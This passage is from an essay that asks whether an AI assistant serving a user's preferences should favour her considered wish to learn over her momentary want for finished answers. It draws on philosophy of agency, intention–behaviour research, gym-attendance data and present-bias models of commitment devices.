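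Watson himself looks for authority in a person's values, which he identifies with the principles and ends that, in a cool and honest moment, she would put forward as making for a good, fulfilling and defensible life. What we want and what we value can differ in two ways. We may want something we don't value at all, as when a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face but sees nothing to be said for doing so. More often, we value what we want but want it more strongly than we value it. The student thinks rest is good, but tonight she wants it more than she values it.

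On Watson's view, people facing a decision usually start by asking what is most worth doing, not which of their desires should move them. If the student concludes that working through the problem is worth an hour of her evening, she will also want her desire to work to prevail, but that volition follows from her judgement and gets its authority from it. Defenders can accept this and lose little, because the reply needed volitions that favour learning, and Watson explains how such volitions can get their authority.

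Watson's account makes the priority of the wish less automatic. A person's values yield a judgement about what to do, all things considered, in her particular circumstances. Someone who values understanding statistics can sincerely judge, after a long day and before an early start, that she should go to bed. She can also do something she does not judge best without being at odds with herself. Watson later conceded, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), that people may freely do what is fun while thinking something else more valuable. A student who skips a problem set to go dancing, and has no regrets, has not obviously failed in a way that her assistant should have prevented.

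### Borrowed wishes and sound wants

A second student took statistics because her engineer parents told her that capable people are good with numbers. She feels guilty whenever she is not studying and wishes she wanted to study more. But if a friend asks her in a calm moment why statistics matters, she has no answer that she believes. She has slept badly all week, and tonight she wants to stop studying.

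The engineers' daughter's volition may be genuine by Frankfurt's standards, since its origin is irrelevant to them, but Watson would not count it among her values. He describes a man whose upbringing left him averse to divorce even though he sees no justification for staying in his marriage. Such attitudes are easy to mistake for values, because people express them in moral language and feel guilty when they go against them. Heathwood makes a similar point about a person whose severe religious upbringing left her with an objection to innocent pleasures. It would be best for her to lose the objection, but if she cannot, she does better to enjoy the pleasures despite it. The same advice seems right for the engineers' daughter, because an assistant that made her finish the problem would be serving her parents' wishes.

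Where a wish came from does not settle the matter, though, since most people get their values from somebody. Another engineer's child might have grown up with the same lectures and come to find statistics beautiful. She differs in that she can say why statistics is worth the trouble, and would still say so if she thought about how she came to believe it.

The want for rest also deserves more weight than the phrase "momentary want" suggests, because a want can be brief and still be for something the person values on reflection. Watson insists that some of the most worthwhile things in life depend on appetite. We value eating partly because we get hungry, and most of us would feel the loss if tasteless capsules always removed our hunger before we noticed it. We value an evening off in the same way.

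The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that a desire a person disowns can be a better guide than their considered judgement. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery in Mark Twain's novel. Huck has absorbed the morality of a slave-owning society and believes that he ought to turn Jim in. When his chance comes, he cannot do it, and he blames his own weakness. Arpaly thinks that Huck deserves credit because he is moved by seeing Jim as a fellow human being, which his time with Jim has taught him to do, even though he could not state this as a reason.

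The second student may be in a position like Huck's, though with less at stake. Her supposed laziness could be a sound response to exhaustion and to a subject that does not suit her. An assistant that always backed the desire its user approved of would have told Huck to keep his resolution, and in that case it would also encourage the student to act on her guilt rather than her good sense.

Huck's example refutes any rule that the approved desire should always prevail, but it does not show that disowned desires are usually better. Huck is reluctant to turn Jim in because he is responding to something important about Jim, whereas a student often wants to be finished with a problem set only because the problem is hard. Arpaly's argument also relies on a standard by which Huck's desire is better, and someone who defends AI by appeal to preferences alone cannot simply adopt that standard. The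 assistant can instead consider the student's other preferences. If she cares about her health and would drop the course if she didn't feel guilty, her own preferences support her desire to rest.

Whittingham, in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, concludes from difficulties like these that no part of the self has special authority, whether higher-order desires, values or core commitments. She argues instead that a person acts more autonomously when she decides from a richer and broader perspective. This treats the two sides of the student's conflict more evenly. A request the student types while thinking only about the time has a weak claim, but so does a resolution she made after an inspiring lecture while her mind was only on the lecturer. If she has thought about the exam, her sleep and what she wants from the course, and still asks for the answer, the assistant has little reason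 to think it knows better.

### Whether there is a settled preference to serve

The argument so far has assumed that the student has a settled view of how learning and rest compare, even if she does not always act on it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that we have no general reason to expect people to have such a view. They criticise a method popular among behavioural economists, who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. They say the method models a human being as a faultless reasoner trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Russell's proposal is open to the same doubt, because he too wants machines to look past what people do to what they prefer.

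One of their examples is an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. The workers chose unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungry, than after lunch. The time of day when they choose gives them no reason to want a different snack next week, so the choices are inconsistent. But we can't tell from this whether choosing the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake.

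To test whether better reasoning would settle such cases, Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is nearer the front of a cafeteria counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts do not determine which is more valuable, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is in front. So removing every error from Joe's reasoning may not leave a single consistent preference.

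The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that some cases are clear. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets eating sweets, then health matters more to him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer by adding detail to the example. Joe cares about his health and also about life's small pleasures. He admires people who keep their resolutions but thinks that one can be a slave to them. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he would also have regretted having to settle for fruit if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria to buy the cake. We cannot discover the real Joe by asking him which of these moments represents him best, because his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

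The student's preferences on Sunday and Tuesday fit this pattern closely. On Sunday afternoon, with the syllabus in front of her, she regrets last week's finished answers. On Tuesday night she would regret having asked the assistant to withhold them. Her judgment on Sunday is distorted too, because she does not yet have to stay up to do the work. This is a reason not to let Sunday decide, even though Watson's definition of values suggests treating it as the cool moment. Requiring only that her preferences be consistent would not help either, since she could make them consistent by giving up the Sunday resolution.

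Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are simply mistakes. Customers faced with many confusing tariffs often fail to choose the cheapest energy supplier, and we can safely assume that they would rather pay less for the same electricity. The student may make a similar mistake. If she asks for the answer because she wrongly thinks that reading it will teach her as much as working it out, the assistant can correct this factual error without deciding which of her selves is the real one.

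Not all of a person's preferences shift with the setting. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by the economists Bernheim and Rangel to respect a preference if it stays the same when irrelevant circumstances change, and otherwise to leave the matter undecided. They find it rather unhelpful because it leaves so much undecided. However, it gives the student's volition a use that Watson's objection doesn't rule out. The volition has no special authority over her other desires, but it is good evidence that her wish to learn is stable. Even late on Tuesday, while she is asking for the answer, she wants that wish to win, so it is more than a product of Sunday afternoons.

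### The priority that survives

An assistant can reasonably rank a person's wish to improve above her momentary want under three conditions. She would defend the object of the wish as worth the effort, and not only feel guilty about neglecting it. She formed the wish with a fair idea of what it would demand of her, including effort on tired evenings. She still holds it when the time comes to make that effort. In that case she has already allowed for tonight's want, and giving way to it would satisfy her preferences less well, by her own ranking, than helping her to learn. This meets the requirement that the reason for ranking the wish higher come from her preferences and not from a belief that learning is good for everyone.

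The second-order desire outranks the momentary want only by default, and new facts can change that. If the student has a fever or has decided to drop the course, her want for a quick answer may be the better guide, because her September resolution did not account for either. The default also applies to the term as a whole more than to any one night, so an assistant that treated every request for an answer as a lapse would misread even her considered preference.

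This is weaker than the claim that higher-order desires outrank lower ones, and it covers fewer people. It does not cover someone who merely wishes she were the studious type, or the engineers' daughter. Many others will be like Joe, who values both progress and ease but balances them differently from one hour to the next. Neither coaching nor the finished answer is what such people really prefer, so an assistant that aims only to satisfy preferences has no ground for choosing growth.

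## How often people act on their wish to improve

The defence of preference-satisfying AI applies only to people who have a considered wish to improve. Estimates of how many people have this wish depend heavily on how researchers ask about it. If many have it but nearly always choose the easier option, critics can say that their behaviour shows what they really prefer. There is plenty of evidence on behaviour, but most of it concerns exercise and health rather than learning.

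### How common the wish is

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries. The interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" and then asked about the hope behind the answer. Claude classified each person by one main hope. Learning and growth came first for 8.4 per cent, and personal transformation for another 13.7 per cent. The second category includes changing one's behaviour and understanding oneself, but also therapy, better health and companionship. According to Anthropic, about a fifth of people mainly wanted to become someone better. About a third mainly wanted more time, more money or a lighter mental load.

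Probably more than a fifth of these people have some wish to improve, because Claude assigned each of them only one main hope. A freelancer in Japan wanted to use less brain power on clients' problems and have more time to read, which is a wish for ease at work and perhaps for growth outside it. A third of respondents mentioned learning as a benefit of AI somewhere in the interview. But everyone in the sample already used Claude and was willing to talk to it about AI, so they may be more curious than most people.

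People answering open questions also tend to mention whatever comes to mind first. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 people's short descriptions of how an AI should behave. Only 49 per cent asked for truthfulness, and every other value came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. Presumably most of the remaining 51 per cent do not want an AI to lie to them. Similarly, many people who never mention growth may still want it.

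Defenders have more reason to worry about the magic wand, since it delivers results without effort. Someone who says she would use it to learn statistics may want the knowledge but not the work. The psychologists Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, similarly distinguish the intention to reach a goal, such as getting fit, from the intention to do something about it, such as exercising five times a week. Rhodes (2021), in *Multi-Process Action Control in Physical Activity*, traces part of people's failure to exercise to this difference. Anthropic's question mostly elicits the first kind of intention, but in the hard cases the defence depends on people also wanting to do the work.

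People's fears about AI may be better evidence for the wish Russell describes, not to be enfeebled. When the interviewer asked respondents how AI might develop in ways contrary to their values, 16 per cent raised the loss of skills or of the habit of thinking. One respondent in South Korea had earned excellent grades by memorising an AI's answers and reproached themselves most for that. Those who raised the worry were a minority, but they did so unprompted.

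The charge of stagnation also covers people's values, and the interviews are a poor guide to whether people want better ones. A respondent in Hungary hoped to become a better person by copying the emotional intelligence an AI had modelled. Anthropic put this hope in the same category as the wish to feel less anxious, so we cannot tell how many people share the hope of becoming better.

### How often people carry out their intentions

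In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) define intentions as instructions that people give themselves to reach an outcome or take a particular action. An intention is therefore firmer than a wish. A student who tells herself that she will spend Tuesday evening on statistics has an intention, but a man who would love to play the piano may never have formed one. Research on intentions covers the more committed of the people who wish to improve, so the rest probably act on their wish less often.

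The largest body of evidence comes from studies that measure people's intentions first and their behaviour later. In 2002 Sheeran combined ten earlier reviews, which together covered 422 such studies and, according to Prestwich (2015), 82,107 people. The average correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Intentions therefore accounted for 28 per cent (0.53 squared) of the differences in people's behaviour. The other 72 per cent also reflects people who acted without having intended to and people who did more or less than they planned, so it isn't the share of intentions that fail.

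To find out how many intentions fail, researchers sort people by whether they intended to act and whether they did. Sheeran and Webb conclude that people carry out about half of their intentions. They also report that the gap between intention and action comes mainly from people who intend to act and don't, rather than from people who act without intending to. In a review by Rhodes and de Bruijn, 46 per cent of those who intended to be physically active did not follow through (cited in Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond the cross‐section*).

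Some groups are better at acting on their intentions. *From Intention to Enactment* (2026) sorted 1,670 students by whether they intended to exercise regularly and whether they did. Forty-three per cent intended to and did, 24 per cent intended to and did not, 8 per cent exercised without a firm intention, and 25 per cent did neither. So just over a third of the students who intended to exercise regularly did not. But the students reported their own activity, and some may have said they intended to exercise because they were already doing so.

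Existing habits inflate other estimates too. A woman who has run every morning for ten years and intends to continue counts as a success if she does, although she has changed nothing. Conner and Norman found an average correlation of 0.42 between intention and later behaviour across 465 studies, and *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) reports 0.41 for exercise alone. In the studies that allowed for what people were already doing, the correlation falls to 0.22. This lower figure matters more for growth, which usually means starting something new or doing more than before.

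Experiments show that strengthening people's intentions changes their behaviour, but by less than it changes their intentions. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from one another) and behaviour improved by 0.36, enough to move an average person ahead of about 64 per cent of the comparison group. Conner and Norman also describe a review of 11 experiments on exercise, in which intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15.

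All these figures depend on what counts as failure. Someone who plans three runs a week and manages two may count as a failure, although she has carried out most of her plan. Jekauc and colleagues add that researchers often ask about a vague intention, such as exercising regularly over the next six months, and then count the minutes of exercise in a single week. Such mismatches make intentions look less effective than they are. Jekauc and colleagues would prefer to ask people every day from Monday whether they intend to go to Friday's fitness class, and then record who turns up.

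Asking people daily would also show how much their intentions change. In one study that Jekauc and colleagues cite, about half of the variation in how strongly people intended to exercise came from changes within the same person over time, and in another it was 71 per cent. The student may therefore have lost her intention by Tuesday evening, rather than failed to act on it. If she has also stopped wanting to learn, the case for coaching her no longer holds.

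### Who follows through

People are much more likely to act on their intentions if those intentions are stable. Conner and Norman describe a study in which the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people with relatively stable intentions and 0.27 for the rest. In another, an intention to eat healthily better predicted changes in diet six years later if it had stayed the same over six months. Rhodes, Cox and Sayar (2022) likewise find in *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?* that people are more likely to exercise as they intended if their intentions are stable, if they feel committed to them and if other goals do not get in the way.

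People's reasons for an intention also affect whether they act on it. Sheeran and Webb report that people are more likely to carry out intentions based on their own beliefs than those based on social pressure. They are also more likely to reach goals they chose themselves, and goals that involve learning or mastering something rather than performing well. This is encouraging for defenders, because the wishes that people carry out most often resemble the ones that have the best claim on an assistant's help. The engineers' daughter, who studies statistics out of guilt, would be less likely to follow through, and her wish would have a weaker claim on that help.

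Enjoyment predicts behaviour better than a belief that the activity is worthwhile. In one review that Conner and Norman cite, finding an activity pleasant or interesting predicted changes in behaviour even after the reviewers controlled for past behaviour, but judging it useful did not reliably add to the prediction. A wish to enjoy studying therefore has some practical value, since a student who comes to like problem sets will probably do more of them.

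### Gym members who pay not to go

Attendance records can show whether people act on their intentions over months. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs for up to nearly four years. Staff swiped each member's card at every visit, so the data did not depend on memory. New members could pay monthly, with the contract renewing until they cancelled, or pay for a year at a time. At the two more expensive clubs, they could also pay $12 for a single visit or $100 for a ten-visit pass.

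The closest analysis covered 866 people who paid at least $70 a month without a subsidy from an employer. In their first six months, these members went to the gym an average of 4.36 times a month, at $17.27 a visit. Eighty per cent would have paid less for the same number of visits with ten-visit passes. Over a whole membership, the average member on a monthly contract who paid the full price spent $1,423 and could have saved $614.

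The gym members seem to have expected to go more often than they did. The researchers could not ask them, so they interviewed 48 health-club users in a California shopping mall, who predicted an average of 9.5 visits in the coming month. Members of the three clubs averaged 4.17. Only about one in ten of the 866 full-price members went as often as the people in the mall expected to. The mall sample is small, and nobody checked how often those 48 people went, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But overestimating their attendance would explain why members chose flat-fee contracts, since a flat fee would be the right choice for anyone who went 9.5 times a month.

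Attendance also fell, from 5.46 visits in the second month to 4.32 in the sixth, among members who were still enrolled. Those who cancelled a monthly contract let an average of 2.31 full months pass after their last visit, at a cost of $187, although they could cancel with a letter. Since writing a letter requires no exercise, the delay suggests that people expect to do small chores sooner than they do, as well as misjudging their appetite for exercise.

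Most members in the gym study did go to the gym. The typical full-price member went 3.5 times a month, and a quarter went at least 6.5 times. Someone who plans to exercise twice a week but goes only once has fallen well short of her plan, but she is still fitter than if she had stayed at home. Critics who cite the study as proof that people do not want to improve overlook the visits members made.

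Modest help can also increase gym attendance. In 2021 Katherine Milkman and colleagues published a megastudy of exercise in *Nature*. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a megastudy as a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at once on one sample and judges them by the same objective measure. According to *Megastudies*, a later review of the method, thirty scientists working in small teams designed 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise, and the trial included 61,293 people. The researchers randomly assigned these people, all members of a fitness chain, to the programmes. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* reports that the most effective programme, which gave small rewards for coming back after a missed workout, increased weekly visits by up to 27 per cent.

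For someone who goes 4.3 times a month, 27 per cent is just over one extra visit. The figure may also be somewhat high, because the most successful of more than fifty programmes probably did well partly by chance. And a gain over four weeks does little for people's fitness unless they keep going afterwards. Still, a small reward is unlikely to bring back people who had firmly decided that they preferred to stay at home, so some of those who miss a workout must be close to going.

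### Why people fall short

The most common explanation is weakness of will. The student still thinks she should study but gives in to something easier. Sheeran and Webb review several findings that fit this explanation. People who expect to regret a failure are more likely to act, and people who do badly on laboratory tests of impulse control carry out fewer of their intentions. People also talk themselves into exceptions when what they want conflicts with what they think they should do.

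The success of if-then plans also suggests that people's intentions are often sincere. Such a plan links an occasion to a response, for example "if it is eight o'clock on Tuesday, I will open the problem set". Across 94 studies, people who made these plans did 0.65 standard deviations better than people who had only formed an intention. The plan gives a person no new reason to study, so if it works, they probably wanted to study already.

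But if-then plans also help people who forget. In one experiment, 8 per cent of healthy young participants forgot to do what they had intended after a delay of only five seconds, and 24 per cent forgot when they had something else to attend to. A student who forgets her problem set may need only a reminder, since she has not given in to a momentary want.

Another possibility is that people are too optimistic. Undergraduates underestimate how long their coursework will take, and people who set goals when they are calm and well fed don't allow enough for being hungry or agitated later. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the best explanations of their results involve overconfidence, either about self-control or about how efficiently people will get things done. When they asked the 48 people in the mall to suppose they would go to the gym about five times a month, 30 chose the ten-visit pass, so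 a realistic forecast might have led most of the members to pay less without going less often.

Optimism can still be useful. Sheeran and Webb cite a study by Zhang and Fishbach in which people put more effort into optimistic goals than into realistic ones and performed better as a result. Suppose one student plans ten hours of work and does six, while another plans four and does all four. Only the first did less than she intended, but she may well have learned more.

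Some wishes are idle, or exist mainly because other people approve of them. Someone who intends to do something as part of being a certain kind of person can become less likely to do it once others notice the intention, apparently because she already feels that she is that person. If she tells her friends that she is learning Portuguese, she may get most of what she wanted from telling them. The gym members' wish to exercise is harder to dismiss this way because they spent hundreds of dollars. DellaVigna and Malmendier doubt that they were paying to feel virtuous. An annual contract signals more commitment than a monthly one, yet the annual members were less likely to be enrolled after the first year.

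Competing goals can also keep people from acting on their intentions. Conner and Norman report that conflict with other goals weakened the link between intention and exercise in six of nine tests. The link between intention and health behaviour is also weaker among people in deprived circumstances, perhaps because the same goal is harder to reach with less time and money. A nurse who misses her evening class to cover a colleague's shift may have done what she thought best, so her absence is not proof that she cares little about the class or has a weak will.

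These explanations predict different things about the student's missed evening, as the table sets out.

| Explanation | What she thinks when the time comes | What would change her conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness of will | She still wants to study and expects to regret it if she doesn't | Making it easier to start or harder to give in |
| Forgetting | She does not think about it | A reminder |
| Over-optimistic forecast | The work is taking longer, or she is more tired, than she expected | A better forecast might shrink her plans without making her study more |
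| Idle or approved wish | She hardly minds, unless someone asks | Very little, since having the wish is most of what she wanted |
| Competing duties | Something else matters more tonight | More free time, or help with the other duty |

Researchers could tell the explanations apart by asking people about their intentions on Sunday, Tuesday evening and Wednesday, and by randomly giving some of them a reminder or a free evening. Even a year of attendance records cannot distinguish the explanations. More than one may apply to the same person, as when a student makes an unrealistic plan and then gives up on it too easily.

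### How often momentary wants win

The evidence doesn't support any critic who claims that momentary wants reliably defeat the wish to improve. If 46 of every 100 people who intend to exercise fail to do so, the other 54 succeed. Some of the 46 will have forgotten, changed their minds or had something more important to do, so momentary wants defeat fewer than 46 in 100 of these intentions. A higher share of the students succeeded. These rates measure how many people followed through, not how often each person did, and they come mostly from exercise, so they are only a rough guide to how often someone will sit down to study.

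Learning also takes many evenings. Suppose the student plans to work on statistics twice a week for a twelve-week term and keeps to her plan half the time. She will have worked on 12 evenings instead of 24. That is far from stagnation, but it may be too little to pass a course where each week builds on the last. Defenders can point to the evenings she worked as a sign that her wish is real, and argue that an assistant could help her with the ones she missed.

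People with an assistant could also act on their wish to improve less often than the studies of exercise suggest, because those studies describe choices without shortcuts. A gym member who stays at home gets no fitter, but a student who asks an assistant for the answers still has a finished problem set to hand in, so the deadline no longer gives her a reason to solve the problems herself. Even if she has kept half of her resolutions until now, she may keep fewer once an assistant will do the work for her.

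## Why a momentary want can win even when the wish to improve is sincere

A student who plans to study and then asks for the finished answer may still want to learn. In a simple economic model, she wants to learn just as much on Tuesday, when she takes the answer, as she did on Sunday, when she planned to study. She takes it because on Tuesday the effort is immediate and the benefit comes later. In this model, an AI that makes the answer effortless to get can change her behaviour even though her desire to learn stays the same.

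### Present bias

O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) describes a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant task on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours. When 1 April comes, most people are inclined to put the task off, even though it will then take an extra hour. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such preferences present-biased because they give extra weight to whatever happens now.

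Ordinary impatience cannot explain the switch. In the standard economic model, a person discounts the future by the same factor for every day of delay, so she ranks the two dates in the same order whenever she considers them. The daily discount must also be tiny. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) calculate in *Present Bias* that someone who cared 1 per cent less about each day than about the day before would care only 2.6 per cent as much about a day one year away as about today. Nobody is that indifferent to next year, yet many people clearly care more about today than tomorrow.

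The economist David Laibson brought into the study of self-control a formula that earlier economists had devised to describe how one generation cares about the next. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson writes a person's utility at time t as what she experiences now plus a discounted sum of what she will experience later:

U(t) = u(t) + β · [δ · u(t+1) + δ² · u(t+2) + …]

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor, and β measures the bias towards the present. If β is 1, the formula is the standard model. If β is below 1, everything in the future loses the same share of its weight, whether it happens tomorrow or next year. Laibson calls this quasi-hyperbolic discounting because it approximates the hyperbolic curve psychologists had found in the choices of animals and people.

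Laibson illustrates the curve with a β of 0.6. With that value and a δ of 1, a person's preference about the unpleasant task switches. In February the seven hours weigh 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 and the eight hours weigh 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so the person prefers the seven. On 1 April the seven hours weigh 7 and the eight hours still weigh 4.8, so the person prefers the eight.

### What happens when the shortcut is free

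The student has to hand in her problem set whether or not she learns from it. If she studies, she puts in effort c tonight and gets a benefit b later, when she understands more statistics. If she takes the shortcut, she puts in effort e tonight and gets no later benefit. A term is short, so δ can again be 1.

On Sunday all of this lies in the future, so β reduces the benefit and both efforts equally and makes no difference to the comparison. She plans to study if

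b > c − e

On Tuesday night the efforts are immediate and only the benefit is in the future. She studies if

βb > c − e

In both cases, the right-hand side is the extra effort that studying takes compared with the shortcut. If this extra effort lies between βb and b, she will sincerely plan to study and then not do it.

Suppose that understanding the material is worth 10 to her, studying takes 8 units of effort, and β is 0.6, so on Tuesday she weighs the benefit at 6. Before she had an AI assistant, taking a shortcut meant finding a classmate and copying out the work, which took 3 units of effort.

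| Situation | Effort of studying (c) | Effort of the shortcut (e) | Extra effort of studying | Sunday's plan (benefit weighs 10) | Tuesday's choice (benefit weighs 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 3 | 5 | Study | Study |
| AI gives the answer free | 8 | 0 | 8 | Study | Take the answer |
| AI gives the answer free but also makes studying easier | 5 | 0 | 5 | Study | Study |
| AI gives the answer only after some effort | 8 | 3 | 5 | Study | Study |

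The student's choice changes even though b and β are the same in every row. As she values them on Sunday, an evening of study is worth 10 − 8 = 2 and an evening with a free answer is worth 0, so gaining the option makes her worse off. This could not happen to someone with a β of 1, because she would ignore the free answer whenever studying was worth more to her.

Laibson makes a similar argument about savings. Assets that are hard to sell, such as houses and pensions, stop people from spending money they meant to keep. Laibson suggests that financial innovation, by making that money easier to get at, may have contributed to the fall in American savings rates and may even leave people worse off. The trouble of finding a classmate to copy from protected the student in the same way, although nobody designed it to.

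The model also shows how an assistant could get her studying again. If getting the answer still took no effort, the assistant could help her until studying took less than 6 units of effort. Or it could leave studying as hard as it was and make the answer take more than 2 units to get. It could also combine smaller amounts of both. For example, if its explanations reduced the effort of studying to 7 units, getting the answer would only need to take just over 1.

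Requiring an attempt before giving help is one kind of friction. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) describes an experiment in which a program chose when some learners could use an AI assistant. One of them liked having to read and understand the text before getting any help. Another participant, who had no access to AI, thought they might have used it if they had been alone in their room with a deadline approaching, much like the student on Tuesday night. These are participants' opinions and do not show that anyone learned more.

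*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial in which undergraduates with access to AI learned more about a new topic, and a smaller gain remained a week later. They spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, and they enjoyed the work more. But the researchers do not conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall. In ordinary coursework, students decide how long to spend on each task, and those who value learning less are more likely to delegate the work to AI.

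A student can therefore take the free answer without being present-biased. Suppose understanding the material is worth only 7 to her. On Sunday, she would have planned to study when the extra effort was 5, but she will not when it is 8. Taking the free answer on Tuesday then follows her plan. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against using present bias to explain every difference in behaviour. They think some people smoke more than others mostly because they like cigarettes more, or because they faced different prices and had different friends when they were young.

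### Who wants a commitment device

A student who expects to give in on Tuesday can prepare for it on Sunday. She might ask a friend to change the password to her AI account, or agree to forfeit £20 to a classmate if she hands in work she didn't do. Such arrangements, which economists call commitment devices, make a later tempting choice costly or impossible.

Whether she wants a lock on the answer depends on how she expects to behave. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people sophisticated if they foresee their bias and naive if they think they will want on Tuesday what they want on Sunday. With a free answer available, a sophisticated student expects to take it and get nothing from the evening. A lock would give her an evening worth 2, so on Sunday she would accept any lock whose inconvenience to her was less than 2. A naive student expects to study anyway, so she sees no use for the lock and will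 decline it if it is any trouble.

Even a student who knows that she is somewhat biased may decline a lock. If she thinks her β is 0.85, she expects the benefit of studying to weigh 8.5 on Tuesday, which is more than the effort of 8. If she thinks it is 0.7, she will want a lock but may choose one that is too weak. She calculates that any friction above 1 will be enough, and chooses 1.5 so that she can still get at the answer in an emergency. On Tuesday, studying takes 6.5 more effort than getting past the lock, and the benefit weighs only 6, so she takes the answer and bears the friction too, which leaves her worse off than if she had no lock.

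Naive people can lose a great deal even if their bias is slight. Suppose the student has missed a chapter and needs 8 units of effort to catch up. Each day she delays makes the lectures harder to follow, and she loses 0.5 units later on as a result. Her β is 0.9. Catching up today feels like 8, and catching up tomorrow feels like 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65, so she puts it off, and the next day she does the same. After thirty days of honestly meaning to start tomorrow, she has lost 15 units, nearly twice the effort of catching up on the first day. If she were sophisticated, she would know that waiting might mean more than one day's delay. A two-day delay feels like 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is worse than starting now, so she would never put the work off for more than a day.

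Foresight can also do harm when the reward is immediate. Suppose the student allows herself one finished answer in the last four weeks of term. The relief it brings would be worth 5, 7, 10 and 16 in successive weeks, as the work gets harder, and her β is 0.6. If she is naive, she plans to wait for the last week, because 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 beats both 5 and 7. In the third week, though, the relief is worth 10, which is more than 9.6, so she gives in. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would give in during the third week, so in the second week she would compare 7 now with 0.6 × 10 = 6 and take the answer. She foresees this too, so in the first week she compares 5 with 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 and takes the answer then. A student who foresees her own weakness may therefore give in sooner unless she can bind herself.

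### What happens when people are offered commitments

In a study by Ariely and Wertenbroch, which Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) describe, 37 of 51 business students set themselves binding deadlines for their coursework. The deadlines improved their work, although the students did not always choose the best dates.

Fewer people accept commitments that lock up or risk their money. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank in the Philippines that offered 710 clients an account they could not draw on until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was its only extra benefit, but 202 clients (28 per cent) still opened one.

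The researchers had asked clients beforehand to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and then between 200 in six months and 300 in seven. People who take the smaller sum only in the first choice look present-biased. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account, as the model predicts for people who know their own bias. Among men the difference was small and could have been due to chance. The women may also have had other motives, such as keeping money away from relatives.

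Questions about money are an imperfect test of present bias, because someone who can borrow or draw on savings doesn't have to spend money on the day she receives it. O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer experiments in which people choose when to do unpleasant work. They cite one that compared the two methods and found present bias about effort but not about money. That experiment is closer to the student's situation than the savings accounts.

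A year later, clients offered the account had increased their savings by 411 pesos (about $8) more than the control group, or about 81 per cent of what clients had held at the start. But half the accounts received nothing after the opening deposit. A third group had received the same visit and encouragement to save, but no offer of a locked account. The average gain over this group was not statistically significant, though clients offered the lock were more likely to have increased their savings at all. When 110 accounts reached the dates their owners had set, the owners of 109 left the money in.

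Giné and colleagues tested a harsher commitment with the same bank. Smokers could pay money into an account for six months and would lose all of it to charity if they then failed a urine test for nicotine. Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 73 per cent said they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives and 18 per cent wanted to stop now, but only 11 per cent signed. Even so, the offer made smokers 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass a surprise test after a year, when no money was at stake, which raised the rate of quitting by more than a third. People who signed were more likely to have been avoiding situations that made them want to smoke, which suggests they knew their own weakness.

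Yet 66 per cent of those who signed failed to quit. Many people also failed in another Philippine experiment, in which Anett John let clients choose their own savings plan and their own penalty for abandoning it. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* (2022), 55 per cent defaulted and paid the penalty, typically one or two days' wages. The clients as a group still saved much more, because those who succeeded saved a lot. In *When Commitment Fails*, John suggests that people may have chosen penalties too small to hold them to their plans. The student who underestimated her bias made the same mistake when she chose friction of 1.5.

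John also reviewed earlier studies and found that often more than half of those who accepted a commitment failed to keep it. The exception was a study of workers in India, who chose a daily output target and earned only half the usual rate for each unit if they missed it. They met their targets 97 per cent of the time, apparently because they chose targets they could already reach and used them to avoid going home early. A student might likewise do better to commit to one honest attempt at each problem than to a term without any finished answers.

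*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2021) reports the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the model. In the study, 1,248 people were offered contracts that penalised them for missing targets at the gym. Many accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. Present bias might lead someone to want one of these contracts but is unlikely to make them want both, so many people must have accepted out of confusion or a vague sense that contracts are good for them. Acceptance also had little to do with how present-biased people were or thought they were.

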